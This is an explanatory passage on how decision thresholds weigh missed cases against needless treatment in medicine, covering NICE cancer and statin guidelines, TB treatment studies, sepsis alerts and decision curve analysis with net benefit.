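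GPs in England now ask most people with symptoms of bowel cancer to do a cheap home test before more expensive hospital investigations. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) detects small amounts of blood. Previously, many of these patients went straight to hospital. According to NICE's *Simple home test prevents thousands of unnecessary bowel cancer referrals*, GPs made 140,000 fewer urgent referrals for suspected bowel cancer in 2024/25 than expected from the pre-pandemic trend, a drop of 22%, while the number of cancers found stayed about the same. This comparison with a trend is weaker evidence than a trial, but referrals for other cancers stayed roughly on trend, so a general fall in demand is unlikely to explain the drop.

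### The 3% threshold for urgent cancer referral

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. Its *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026) generally recommends an urgent referral if more than 3% of people with a given set of symptoms turn out to have cancer. That threshold gives a w of 3/97, or about 1/32, so GPs should accept up to 32 needless referrals to find one cancer.

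The guideline committee did not calculate the 3% threshold from B and H. The previous guideline had used a variety of risk levels, few of them below 5%, and the committee wanted a lower one so more patients would get an early diagnosis. It treated patients' views as central. It found no strong economic studies, because researchers could estimate the cost of extra investigations but knew much less about the benefit of finding cancers sooner. It also considered the side effects of investigations and the anxiety they cause. It settled on 3% partly because it believed hospitals could cope with the extra referrals.

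NICE has since described the threshold as consensus-based and pragmatic. In *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, a critic in the doctors' magazine Pulse complained that the committee gave no cogent argument for using 3% with simple combinations of symptoms instead of a more sophisticated risk assessment. The committee's reasons support a threshold below 5%, but they would support 2% or 4% about as well as 3%. Hospital capacity also influenced the choice, so the ratio of 1/32 is not purely a judgement about how bad the two errors are for patients.

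The committee set a lower threshold for children and young people, without giving a number, because a cured child gains more years of life. This fits Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a larger benefit lowers the threshold. The decision to use 3% for every adult cancer fits less well. The committee considered varying the threshold for cancers with a poor prognosis but decided against it because, for many of them, there was no evidence that earlier detection helps. That is a good reason not to lower the threshold, but if finding a cancer early brings little benefit, a missed referral harms the patient less, and the model gives a threshold above 3%.

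### The thresholds for statins

Statins are drugs that reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes by lowering cholesterol. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* sets the threshold for offering a statin to someone without heart disease at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2015), updated in 2025, uses the same figure.

Converting 10% into a cost ratio takes more care here than for cancer referral. The 10% is the risk of a future event, and a statin prevents only some of those events. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a separate threshold for decisions of this kind:

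risk threshold = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction.

The *relative risk reduction* is the share of events that the treatment prevents. The harm is measured on the same scale as the event. The formula comes from setting the harm of treating everyone equal to the harm of the events prevented. Pulse reported NICE's estimate that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk take a statin, about 20 will avoid heart disease or a stroke. Without statins, about 50 would have had an event, so the relative risk reduction is about 40%.

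At a risk of 10%, statins would therefore prevent about 40 events per 1,000 people. If 10% were the point where harms and benefits balance, ten years on a statin would be as bad as 40/1,000, or 1/25, of a heart attack or stroke. The cost ratio then depends on what "warranted" means:

| A statin is warranted if the person | Share of people at the threshold | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| would have an event without it | 10% | 1/9 |
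| would have an event that it prevents | 4% | 1/24 |

Both ratios describe the same policy. The first compares needless treatment with failing to treat someone who would have an event without a statin, though the drug would prevent only four in ten of those events. The second compares needless treatment with failing to treat someone whose event a statin would have prevented. An analyst who reports a w for a preventive drug should say which comparison it is based on.

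Side effects alone do not easily justify a threshold as high as 10%. NICE found that about 16% of people on high-intensity statins reported muscle pain, but that the statin was the likely cause in only about one in twelve of these cases, or roughly 13 people per 1,000. If muscle pain were the only drawback, the benefits and harms of statins would balance at 10% only if each case were as bad as three heart attacks or strokes. Statins have other drawbacks, such as the inconvenience of taking a pill every day, but these would have to be large to justify the threshold.

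NICE kept its 10% risk threshold for statins for practical reasons, not because it had chosen 10% as the balance point. Its committee found that statins are cost-effective for people below 10% and agreed that wider use would prevent more events. But audit data suggested that doctors were prescribing lipid-lowering treatment to only about half of the people at or above 10%, and the committee expected even fewer of those below 10% to want it. It thought that reaching more of the people with the most to gain would do more good than lowering the threshold. It also made statins an option for anyone who wants them, whatever their risk score, so patients who mind the pills less than average can apply their own ratio.

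American cardiologists adopted a much lower figure in their 2026 guideline, which supports considering treatment from a ten-year risk of 3%. Much of the change from earlier American practice comes from a new risk calculator, PREVENT. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, gives three reasons for the new thresholds: PREVENT produces estimates 40% to 50% lower than the old calculator, a 3% cut-off on PREVENT selects about as many adults as a 5% cut-off on the old one, and trials found a net benefit from statins in people whose ten-year risk was 3% or more.

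A patient who scored 5% on the old calculator would score about 2.5% to 3% on PREVENT. A clinic that switched calculators but kept its 5% cut-off would therefore treat fewer people, even though no one had decided to. The British 10% cut-off is for a different calculator, QRISK3, so the gap between 10% and 3% doesn't measure how differently the two countries weigh the errors.

Who qualifies for treatment also depends on the period over which risk is measured. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a study that used survey data from 10,383 people to estimate that the guideline makes nearly 25 million more American adults eligible for statins than the previous one did. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year risk. According to EBSCO's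 summary of the guideline, doctors may consider a statin for people aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3% if their thirty-year risk is at least 10% and their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL. NICE's committee decided against basing statin treatment on lifetime risk because it could not reliably assess the accuracy of the available tools.

### What doctors' own thresholds look like

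Researchers have compared the model with doctors' judgement most directly in tuberculosis (TB), which doctors often have to treat without a confirmed diagnosis. De Rooij and colleagues searched for studies that estimated a treatment threshold for TB in adults and found only five.

Two of these studies asked health workers for the probability of TB above which they would treat. The researchers also calculated thresholds from the likely outcomes of the disease and the treatment, using either the health workers' own estimates or figures from the literature.

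| | Rwanda (28 people) | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh (242 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold they named | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| Calculated from their own estimates | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Calculated from their own estimates, with cost and regret added | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Calculated from the literature | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The gap is even larger when the thresholds are converted to cost ratios. A threshold of 52.5% means that treating someone without TB is slightly worse than leaving someone with TB untreated, while a threshold of 2.7% means that leaving TB untreated is 36 times as bad as treating someone without it.

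Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to explain this. In Rwanda, the threshold calculated from the health workers' own estimates was almost the same as the one calculated from the literature. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the difference arises when people combine the separate risks into one threshold. They also note that clinicians gave more weight to a death caused by unjustified treatment than to other deaths, which resembles the omission bias described earlier. Pressure on clinics with few resources may also raise the threshold. Adding cost and regret raised the calculated threshold to 11.9% in Rwanda, still far below 52.5%, and slightly lowered it in the South Asian study.

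The doctors were not necessarily wrong. Few people can express how sure they need to be as a percentage, and someone who answers "50%" may only mean that the disease should be more likely than not. The calculations also leave things out. A calculation that counts only the drugs' side effects makes H too small, because a patient without TB who is treated for it may have another serious illness that goes untreated in the meantime.

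Boyles and colleagues, whose study de Rooij and colleagues also review, estimated the treatment threshold from doctors' choices instead of asking them for a percentage. They presented doctors in South Africa with a series of imaginary patients with HIV, varied the probability of TB at random, and asked whether the doctors would treat, test or do neither. They then used the accuracy of Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid genetic test, to calculate the range of TB probabilities in which testing makes sense.

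| Patient | Treatment threshold without a test | Implied w | Test between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient, stable | 79.6% | 3.9 | 8.2% and 97% |
| Inpatient, unstable | 3.4% | 0.035 | 0.08% and 23% |
| Outpatient, stable | 74.5% | 2.9 | 6.2% and 96% |
| Outpatient, unstable | 29.1% | 0.41 | 0.92% and 77% |

The doctors were far more willing to treat patients who might die soon, as they should be under the model. A doctor who doesn't treat a stable patient today can reconsider next week, so a false refusal may only delay treatment briefly. That could explain the high ratios for stable patients, where a w of 3.9 makes an unneeded course of treatment almost four times as bad as untreated TB. The same disease can therefore need very different thresholds, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that one patient's threshold changes as their condition improves or gets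 worse.

Patients may have their own thresholds. Vickers and colleagues suggest a plausible range of 10% to 40% for men deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy, which corresponds to a w between 1/9 and 2/3. They guessed this range rather than measuring what men would choose.

### Thresholds based on regret

Some researchers think that doctors depart from the model because they want to avoid regret, and they have built regret into the threshold. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose a way to measure it. The decision-maker rates two feelings on a pair of scales. *Regret of omission* is the regret of failing to treat someone who needed it, and *regret of commission* is the regret of treating someone who didn't. The threshold is then

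1/(1 + regret of omission / regret of commission).

A doctor who rates the first at 60 and the second at 20 has a ratio of 3 and should treat above 25%.

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with anticipated feelings in place of measured outcomes. The threshold changes only if one error causes more regret per unit of harm than the other. Suppose the benefit is 9 and the harm is 1, but a doctor feels twice as much regret per unit for harm she causes than for benefit she fails to provide. The ratio falls from 9 to 4.5, and her threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. If regret instead grew with the square of the harm, the ratio would be 81 and the threshold would fall to about 1.2%. So regret can make doctors either more or less willing to treat.

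*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested these ideas by surveying 41 people, all but two of them practising doctors, about six imaginary patients. Three might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and three might have had a relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. Within each group, the benefit of treatment relative to its harm was medium, high or low. The probability of disease was 50% in all three embolism cases. The survey gave respondents figures for benefits and harms and, before the first case of each disease, the threshold above which the standard model recommends treatment.

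| Case | Benefit relative to harm | Doctors who treated | Median regret ratio | Threshold from that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | High | 41 of 41 | 5.26 | 16% |
| Embolism | Medium | 40 of 41 | 3.18 | 24% |
| Embolism | Low | 16 of 41 | 0.98 | 51% |
| Leukaemia | High | 36 of 41 | 1.94 | 34% |
| Leukaemia | Medium | 27 of 41 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Leukaemia | Low | 8 of 41 | 0.50 | 67% |

As the model predicts, fewer doctors chose treatment as its benefit fell relative to its harm. But they differed widely in how they weighed the errors. In the medium embolism case, their regret ratios ranged from 0.75 to 49.5, which gives thresholds from 57% down to 2%.

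The standard model recommended treatment in all six cases. The doctors went against it in 78 of 246 decisions, each time by refusing to treat. They did so even though the researchers had explained the recommendation, and 29 of the 41 doctors said they knew the principles of decision analysis, so a simple arithmetic error is an unlikely explanation.

The regret threshold matched 76% of the decisions, compared with 68% for the standard one. A third model did best, matching 85%. It assumes that people combine deliberate calculation with quick intuition, and it adjusts the standard threshold by a factor of

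1 + [γ/(2(1 − γ))] × (H₁/H₂) × (1 − B₁/H₁).

B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm as the doctor feels them, H₂ is the harm according to the evidence, and γ ranges from 0 for pure calculation towards 1 for pure intuition. Suppose the standard threshold is 10%, γ is 0.5, and H₁ equals H₂ and is twice B₁. The factor is then 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.25, which raises the threshold to 12.5%.

These results are weak evidence that either alternative correctly describes how doctors think. The standard model recommended treatment every time, so it could not match any refusal, and any model that sometimes predicted a refusal had an advantage. The doctors also made their decisions and rated their regret in the same survey, so each answer may have influenced the other. Djulbegovic and colleagues call for larger studies.

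Even if regret explains doctors' decisions, it may not justify them. Ritov and Baron's objection to parents who avoid vaccines for fear of regret also applies here, because the patient bears the result of a choice that spares the doctor regret. Using regret is easier to justify when patients rate their own, since their ratings may reflect outcomes they care about that death rates leave out.

### Cut-offs in screening and alert software

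Many medical thresholds apply to a measurement or a score instead of a probability. For years, GPs in England referred women for further investigation if a blood test for CA125, a protein often raised in ovarian cancer, reached 35 IU/ml. NICE says this fixed cut-off can miss cancers in older women and lead to unnecessary investigations in younger ones. It proposed age-based cut-offs in a draft open for comment until February 2026. The same CA125 level means a higher probability of cancer in an older woman, so under a single cut-off, the probability of cancer at which women are referred is higher for older women.

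The best way to judge a change in a cut-off is to look at the extra cases it adds. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* announced that people in the bowel screening programme would have a colonoscopy if their FIT result reached 80 micrograms of blood per gram, instead of 120. NHS England expected to offer 35% more colonoscopies and to find about 600 more cancers early each year, an increase of about 11%. On these figures, each additional colonoscopy is less than a third as likely to find a cancer as an existing one (11/35, or 0.31). The programme's average yield would not show this difference. The lower cut-off should also find high-risk polyps in about 2,000 more people, and doctors can remove these polyps before they turn into cancer, so counting only cancers understates the benefit.

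Hospitals face the same choice with software that monitors patients' records for signs of danger. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target because delays in treatment can be fatal. The software typically recalculates a risk score throughout a patient's stay, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The hospital may start from a range recommended by the developer and then consider how many alerts its staff can handle.

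*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated a model made by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. The study applied the model, with a cut-off score of 6, to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
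|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of those with sepsis would have gained little from an alert, because their doctors had already acted. Only 183 patients, or one in every 38 flagged, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

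Whether such alerts are worthwhile depends on the weights. Suppose the alerts help only those 183 patients and the other 6,788 checks are wasted. The alerts are then better than no alerts if overlooking one of the 183 is more than 37 times as bad as a wasted check. That ratio seems easy to accept if a check takes a nurse two minutes, but harder if each check leads to blood tests and unnecessary antibiotics, or if staff start ignoring real alerts because so many are false. Another cut-off or another model might also do better. Epic has since revised its model, so these figures describe the earlier version.

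*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of warnings about unsafe prescriptions and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A high override rate can mean that staff have stopped paying attention, but it can also mean that they are correctly rejecting false alarms. If 12% of a system's alerts are true, as in Michigan, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 88% of them. To find out which is happening, a hospital has to follow up the patients whose alerts staff overrode and count how many needed treatment.

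## Comparing clinical rules across a range of thresholds

A hospital that adopts a prediction model will use it for patients who weigh the two errors differently, so it needs to know whether the model helps at more than one threshold. *Decision curve analysis* scores a rule at many thresholds and plots the results. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) and applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, two small glands next to the prostate. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains that the surgeon must decide whether to remove these glands before anyone can confirm whether the cancer has reached them. Leaving their tips in place helps preserve continence, but the cancer may return if it had already spread there.

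### Net benefit

The vertical axis of a decision curve shows *net benefit*. If treatment is the positive call and t is the threshold, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of sick patients treated, FP is the number of healthy patients treated, and n is the total number of patients. The last factor, the odds at the threshold, is the cost ratio w.

The odds are the right weight because the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm for a patient exactly at the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, so each needless treatment offsets a quarter of the benefit of a justified one.

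The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a very similar measure in 1884. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives his formula as the profit from all true positives minus the loss from all false positives, divided by the number of cases. Dividing this by the profit from one true positive gives net benefit, so the analyst needs only the ratio of the loss from one false positive to the profit from one true positive.

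The unit of net benefit is therefore one true positive. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 sick patients in every 100 and treating nobody else.

In the payment office, paying is the positive call. Under Rule A, the office pays 880 warranted requests and 10 unwarranted ones, so the rule's net benefit is (880 − 10w)/1,000. Rule B's net benefit is (810 − 3w)/1,000. Paying everyone gives (900 − 100w)/1,000, and paying no one always gives 0.

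| Cost ratio w | Threshold | Rule A | Rule B | Pay everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.879 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.870 | 0.807 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0.680 | 0.750 | −1.100 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −0.120 | 0.510 | −9.100 |

If fraud hardly matters, paying everyone is best because screening does more harm than good. At a ratio of 100, rule A does more harm than paying no one.

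Net benefit equals the base rate minus the total cost per case, with cost measured in false refusals, so ranking rules by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by total cost. At a ratio of 20, rule A's total cost was 220, or 0.220 per case, so its net benefit is 0.900 − 0.220 = 0.680. Flores and colleagues derive the same relationship in terms of regret, the extra cost compared with perfect decisions.

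### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the base rate and falls as the threshold rises, crossing zero where the threshold equals the base rate. At any threshold, the best option is the one with the highest line.

For a model that gives probabilities, the analyst counts everyone at or above the threshold as positive, so changing the threshold changes both the weight and who gets treated. For a yes-or-no test, or the office's two rules, only the weight changes.

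Vickers and colleagues applied the method to the 740 men described earlier. Their model used two PSA measurements, age and a physical examination. The table compares the model's net benefit with that of biopsying everyone, which is calculated from the number of cancers.

| Threshold | Weight of a needless biopsy | Model | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.159 | 0.129 | 0 |
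| 25% | 0.33 | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 0.094 | −0.139 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.055 | −0.851 | 0 |

When the usual practice is to treat everyone, the model's lead is easier to understand as treatments avoided, which is the lead multiplied by (1 − t)/t. At a threshold of 25%, the lead is 0.104 and the multiplier is 3, so the model is as good as a method that avoids about 31 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers.

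A model beats treating no one if the share of sick patients among those it selects is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone if the share of sick patients among those it leaves out is below the threshold. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains both conditions in terms of calibration and the share of positive predictions that are correct.

A badly calibrated model can fail either condition even if it ranks patients well. In an example from Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer hears that his risk is 4% and refuses a biopsy. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line for the highest net benefit the model could reach with perfect recalibration. The gap between this line and the model's own curve is the most net benefit that recalibration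 could add. In their simulated data, the gap was substantial for thresholds between 10% and 60%.

### Why the curve cannot supply the threshold

A curve calculated from diagnoses and predictions can't show which threshold to use, because the threshold expresses how bad one error is compared with the other, and the curve contains no information about that. Some investigators have found that a model does best at thresholds of 30% to 40% and concluded that patients should have treatment if their risk is above 30% to 40%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg call this a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding".

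Tuning the threshold to maximise net benefit would push it towards zero, where everyone gets a biopsy. In the biopsy data, the model's net benefit falls from 0.159 to 0.055 as the threshold rises, because each needless biopsy counts for more. Choosing the threshold where the model has its biggest lead over the better of the two simple strategies ignores the harm of a biopsy. With a calibrated model, that lead is always largest when the threshold equals the base rate, here 26%, which is also the threshold built into Youden's index.

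Once somebody has chosen w, however, analysts can still adjust the cut-off on the model's score to correct for poor calibration, as Elkan suggested.

Limited capacity can also influence a threshold, as it did for NICE's cancer referrals. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility* makes the same point about places in school programmes.

### Choosing a range of thresholds

Nobody can name one threshold for all patients, so analysts choose a plausible range. They should choose it before seeing the curve, since otherwise they can pick the range where their model looks best.

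*A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* gives two reasons for the lower end of its 10% to 40% range: a man probably wouldn't want a biopsy for a risk below 10%, and few clinicians are likely to do ten or more biopsies to find one cancer. Vickers and colleagues reason similarly about the upper end, because a threshold of 50% would mean treating a needless biopsy as equally bad as a missed cancer. The 2019 guide stops at 20% when only aggressive cancers count, which makes sense because missing one of those is worse.

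*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests finding the weight by asking about common medical practice. A weight found this way has the same weakness as any other weight inferred from practice.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handled the range of thresholds well in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*. They compared models that classify breast cell samples as malignant or benign, and plotted results for thresholds from 5% to 95%. But they specified in advance that they would mainly interpret 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts 19 times as much as a false alarm at 5%, and 2.3 times as much at 30%. They also said that a positive result would lead to an expert review, a tissue examination or both. A reader who thinks a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm can see that the chosen range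 doesn't cover that view.

Their choice of cut-offs fits less well with this range. One cut-off maximises Youden's index, which implies a threshold of 37% in their data. On the published rates, it finds 204 of the 212 cancers with 3 false alarms. Another, chosen for high sensitivity, finds 210 with 48 false alarms. The more sensitive cut-off finds six more cancers but gives 45 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed cancer is more than 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below about 12%. Which cut-off is better therefore depends on where the threshold falls in the range.

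By contrast, *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model*, a study of patients with ulcerative colitis, reports that its model beats both simple strategies at thresholds from about 6% to 90% and treats this as evidence of clinical utility. Missing a patient at risk counts as about 16 times as bad as a needless intervention at the 6% threshold, while the needless intervention counts as nine times as bad at 90%. Hardly any clinician would accept both weights for the same decision. The range comes from where the model's line crosses those of the simple strategies, so it reflects the model's performance rather than anyone's values.

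Other studies choose narrower ranges but justify them with something other than harm. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds of 5% to 20%, partly because they are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. But if the response is only closer monitoring, a 3% risk might justify it. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* chooses 5% to 30% because GPs cannot confidently decide about further testing in that range. But their uncertainty doesn't establish how bad an unnecessary blood test would be. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* describes the decision only as "whatever clinical action would be taken", so a reader can't tell which harms to compare.

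A study can state its decision clearly and still use an implausible range of thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) considers whether patients due for a CT scan of the heart's arteries should go straight to angiography, an invasive examination. The model predicts who will have angiography within 90 days of the scan anyway. A true positive therefore saves a patient one scan, while a false positive gives a patient an invasive procedure they would otherwise have avoided. The study reports results at thresholds from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold implies that it is acceptable to send 19 people for needless angiography to spare one person a CT scan. Most people would probably consider needless angiography worse than an extra CT scan, which would put the threshold above 50%.

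A threshold of 50% needs a justification too. Dehghani, Norouzi and colleagues (2026), in *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, predict whether a wound infection involves MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. They describe 50% as a "neutral" reference point, while making clear that it weights the two errors equally and isn't a recommended clinical boundary. They also publish the prediction for each of their 36 main cases, 11 of which were MRSA, so it is possible to try other weights:

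| Threshold | Missed MRSA compared with needless treatment | Model | Treat everyone for MRSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equally bad | 0.222 | −0.389 |
| 20% | 4 times as bad | 0.236 | 0.132 |
| 10% | 9 times as bad | 0.219 | 0.228 |

The model has a large lead at a threshold of 50%, but at 10% it does slightly worse than treating everyone. Its usefulness therefore depends on how dangerous it is to delay the right antibiotic.

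### When the data have the wrong base rate

Net benefit depends on how common the disease is, so a curve from one population may not apply to another. This is a particular problem in case-control studies, where researchers deliberately include a high proportion of people with the disease.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and the threshold is 10%. In a study where half the participants are sick, the test has a net benefit of 0.389, compared with 0.444 for treating everyone. In a population where 5% are sick, the test has a net benefit of 0.019, compared with −0.056 for treating everyone. Doctors who relied on the study to treat this population would reject a test that would help their patients.

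Researchers can correct this if they know how they selected the participants. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, give each person a weight equal to one divided by the probability of being selected. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten people. They tested this with a breast cancer model in a large Dutch population study. In the full population, there were 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In case-control samples from the same population, this ratio was 18.38 without weights and 1.68 with them. Weighting also removed the bias in net benefit.

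### Small samples

In the MRSA example, the result at the 10% threshold depends on a single patient. The model missed this person's MRSA because the laboratory test had not detected the bacterium. If the test had detected it, the model's net benefit would have been 0.247, higher than that of treating everyone.

Even so, advocates of decision curves have often left out confidence intervals. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg compare the choice to choosing between two bus routes home. If the average journey took 30 minutes on one and 35 on the other, someone in a hurry should take the faster route even if the difference wasn't statistically significant. The argument works when someone has to choose now and switching is free. But replacing an established practice has costs, and a hospital can often wait for more data. Vickers and colleagues had accepted in 2008 that clinicians may want to be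 confident that a new model won't make care worse.

Vickers (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, recommends two other ways to account for uncertainty. The *probability of benefit* is the chance that the model is better than the alternative. The *value of information* is how much further research would be expected to improve decisions by reducing the uncertainty. Both are more useful than a significance test because they help a hospital decide whether to adopt the model now or study it further.

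Separately, testing a model on the patients used to build it can overstate its performance. Vickers and colleagues describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. When tested on those same patients, the model would typically rank a sick patient above a healthy one about 70% of the time, but it would do so only half the time on new patients.

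They recommend *cross-validation*, in which analysts repeatedly build the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. They tried this on small samples of the biopsy data, each with 20 cancers. At a threshold of 35%, the uncorrected net benefit averaged 0.105, compared with 0.094 in the full data, and cross-validation reduced the average to 0.082. The uncorrected values varied far more than this between samples, with 90% falling between 0.047 and 0.167, and cross-validation cannot make up for having so few patients.

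### Harm from the test itself

The basic formula assumes that using the model or test involves no harm or expense. That is reasonable for a calculation based on existing records, but not for an invasive test.

Vickers and Elkin's solution is to ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. One divided by this number is the *test harm*, which the analyst subtracts from the net benefit. The test harm equals the cost T in Pauker and Kassirer's model divided by the benefit of treatment.

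The 2019 guide describes a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer that finds 40% of cancers and clears 90% of the other men. If 10% of the men have aggressive cancer, the test's net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0. A doctor willing to test at most 100 men to find one cancer would subtract 0.01 for the harm of testing and still use the test, but one willing to test at most 20 would subtract 0.05 and reject it.

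### Adding up net benefit across thresholds

If one model has the highest net benefit at every plausible threshold, differences in patients' preferences don't affect which model to choose. If the curves cross, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg would call the model's benefit unproven, or claim it only for people with certain preferences. Other researchers want a single score. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* proposes one, and *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* adds up net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a framework tested on screening for opioid misuse.

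Millard and colleagues object that net benefits at different thresholds are not generally comparable. The formula gives every true positive a value of 1, whatever the threshold. But thresholds can differ because treatment helps some patients more than others. Younger men may want a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer because they have more years of life to gain.

Flores and colleagues agree that net benefit is unsuitable for averaging and propose a version of the *Brier score* instead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It is also an average of error costs over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. Critics had objected that clinicians would never use many of these thresholds, so Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible interval, such as 5% to 20%.

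This deals with the implausible thresholds but keeps another assumption, that the costs of the two errors always add up to the same total. Millard and colleagues point out that this is often untrue. Suppose a hospital is thinking of replacing its current model for two equally large groups of men. The threshold is 10% for the younger group and 40% for the older group. The new model's net benefit is 0.01 lower for the younger men and 0.02 higher for the older men.

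| Assumption | Younger men | Older men | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cancer is worth the same in both groups (net benefit) | −0.010 | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| The two error costs add up to 1 in both groups (Brier score) | −0.009 | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| A needless biopsy costs 1 in both groups | −0.090 | +0.030 | −0.060 |

The new model is better under the first two assumptions, and the old one is better under the third. Under the third, finding a cancer is worth 9 in a younger man and 1.5 in an older man, so the new model's loss among younger men outweighs its gain among older men. Millard and colleagues note that older men also have more complications from biopsies, which would make that gain more valuable. With these figures, a needless biopsy would have to be more than three times as bad for an older man as for a younger one before the new model was better. A hospital that can't estimate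 such differences should report the two groups separately.

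## Testing whether a conclusion survives other weights

The payment office still has to check how much its choice between rules A and B depends on the weight it gives to a false execution. It can do this with a *sensitivity analysis*, repeating the calculation with other plausible weights to see whether the conclusion changes. There are two ways to repeat the calculation, and they can give opposite answers.

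### Re-scoring and re-deciding

*Re-scoring* keeps every decision the same and changes only the costs of the errors. Rule A makes 20 false refusals and 10 false executions at every weight, so it costs 20 + 10w. The office can use re-scoring to choose between two finished rules. The method suits rules that nobody can adjust, such as a legal limit or a product with a locked setting.

In *re-deciding*, each rule gets a new threshold for each weight, so the error counts change as well. The office can then see which scoring system would work best once it is set up for a given weight. A decision curve for a probability model works this way, as does the factory rule from Jiang and Yang, which requires a larger margin as w rises. They found that the change mainly affects processes close to the required quality level.

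An analyst who re-decides for one rule and only re-scores the other can get a misleading result. Suppose rules A and B are the default settings of two software products, and each product also has a stricter setting. With w at 20, the costs are:

| Product | Default: false refusals, false executions | Cost | Strict: false refusals, false executions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 10 | 220 | 80, 3 | 140 |
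| B | 90, 3 | 150 | 110, 1 | 130 |

B has the lower cost whether both products keep their default settings or the office picks the best setting for each. But if the analyst tunes A and leaves B at its default, A appears better, with a cost of 140 against 150 for B. Tuning only one product always favours that product, because a choice of settings can lower its cost on the audited requests but never raise it. The comparison would be fair only if B had no other setting.

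Re-deciding also requires a method for choosing the new threshold, and the method can determine the winner. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same test data. They treated all action thresholds from 0% to 100% as equally likely and calculated each model's average loss:

| How the user sets the cut-off | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
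|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the action threshold, trusting the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By rank, for example refusing the lowest 30% of cases when the action threshold is 30% | 0.188 | 0.248 |

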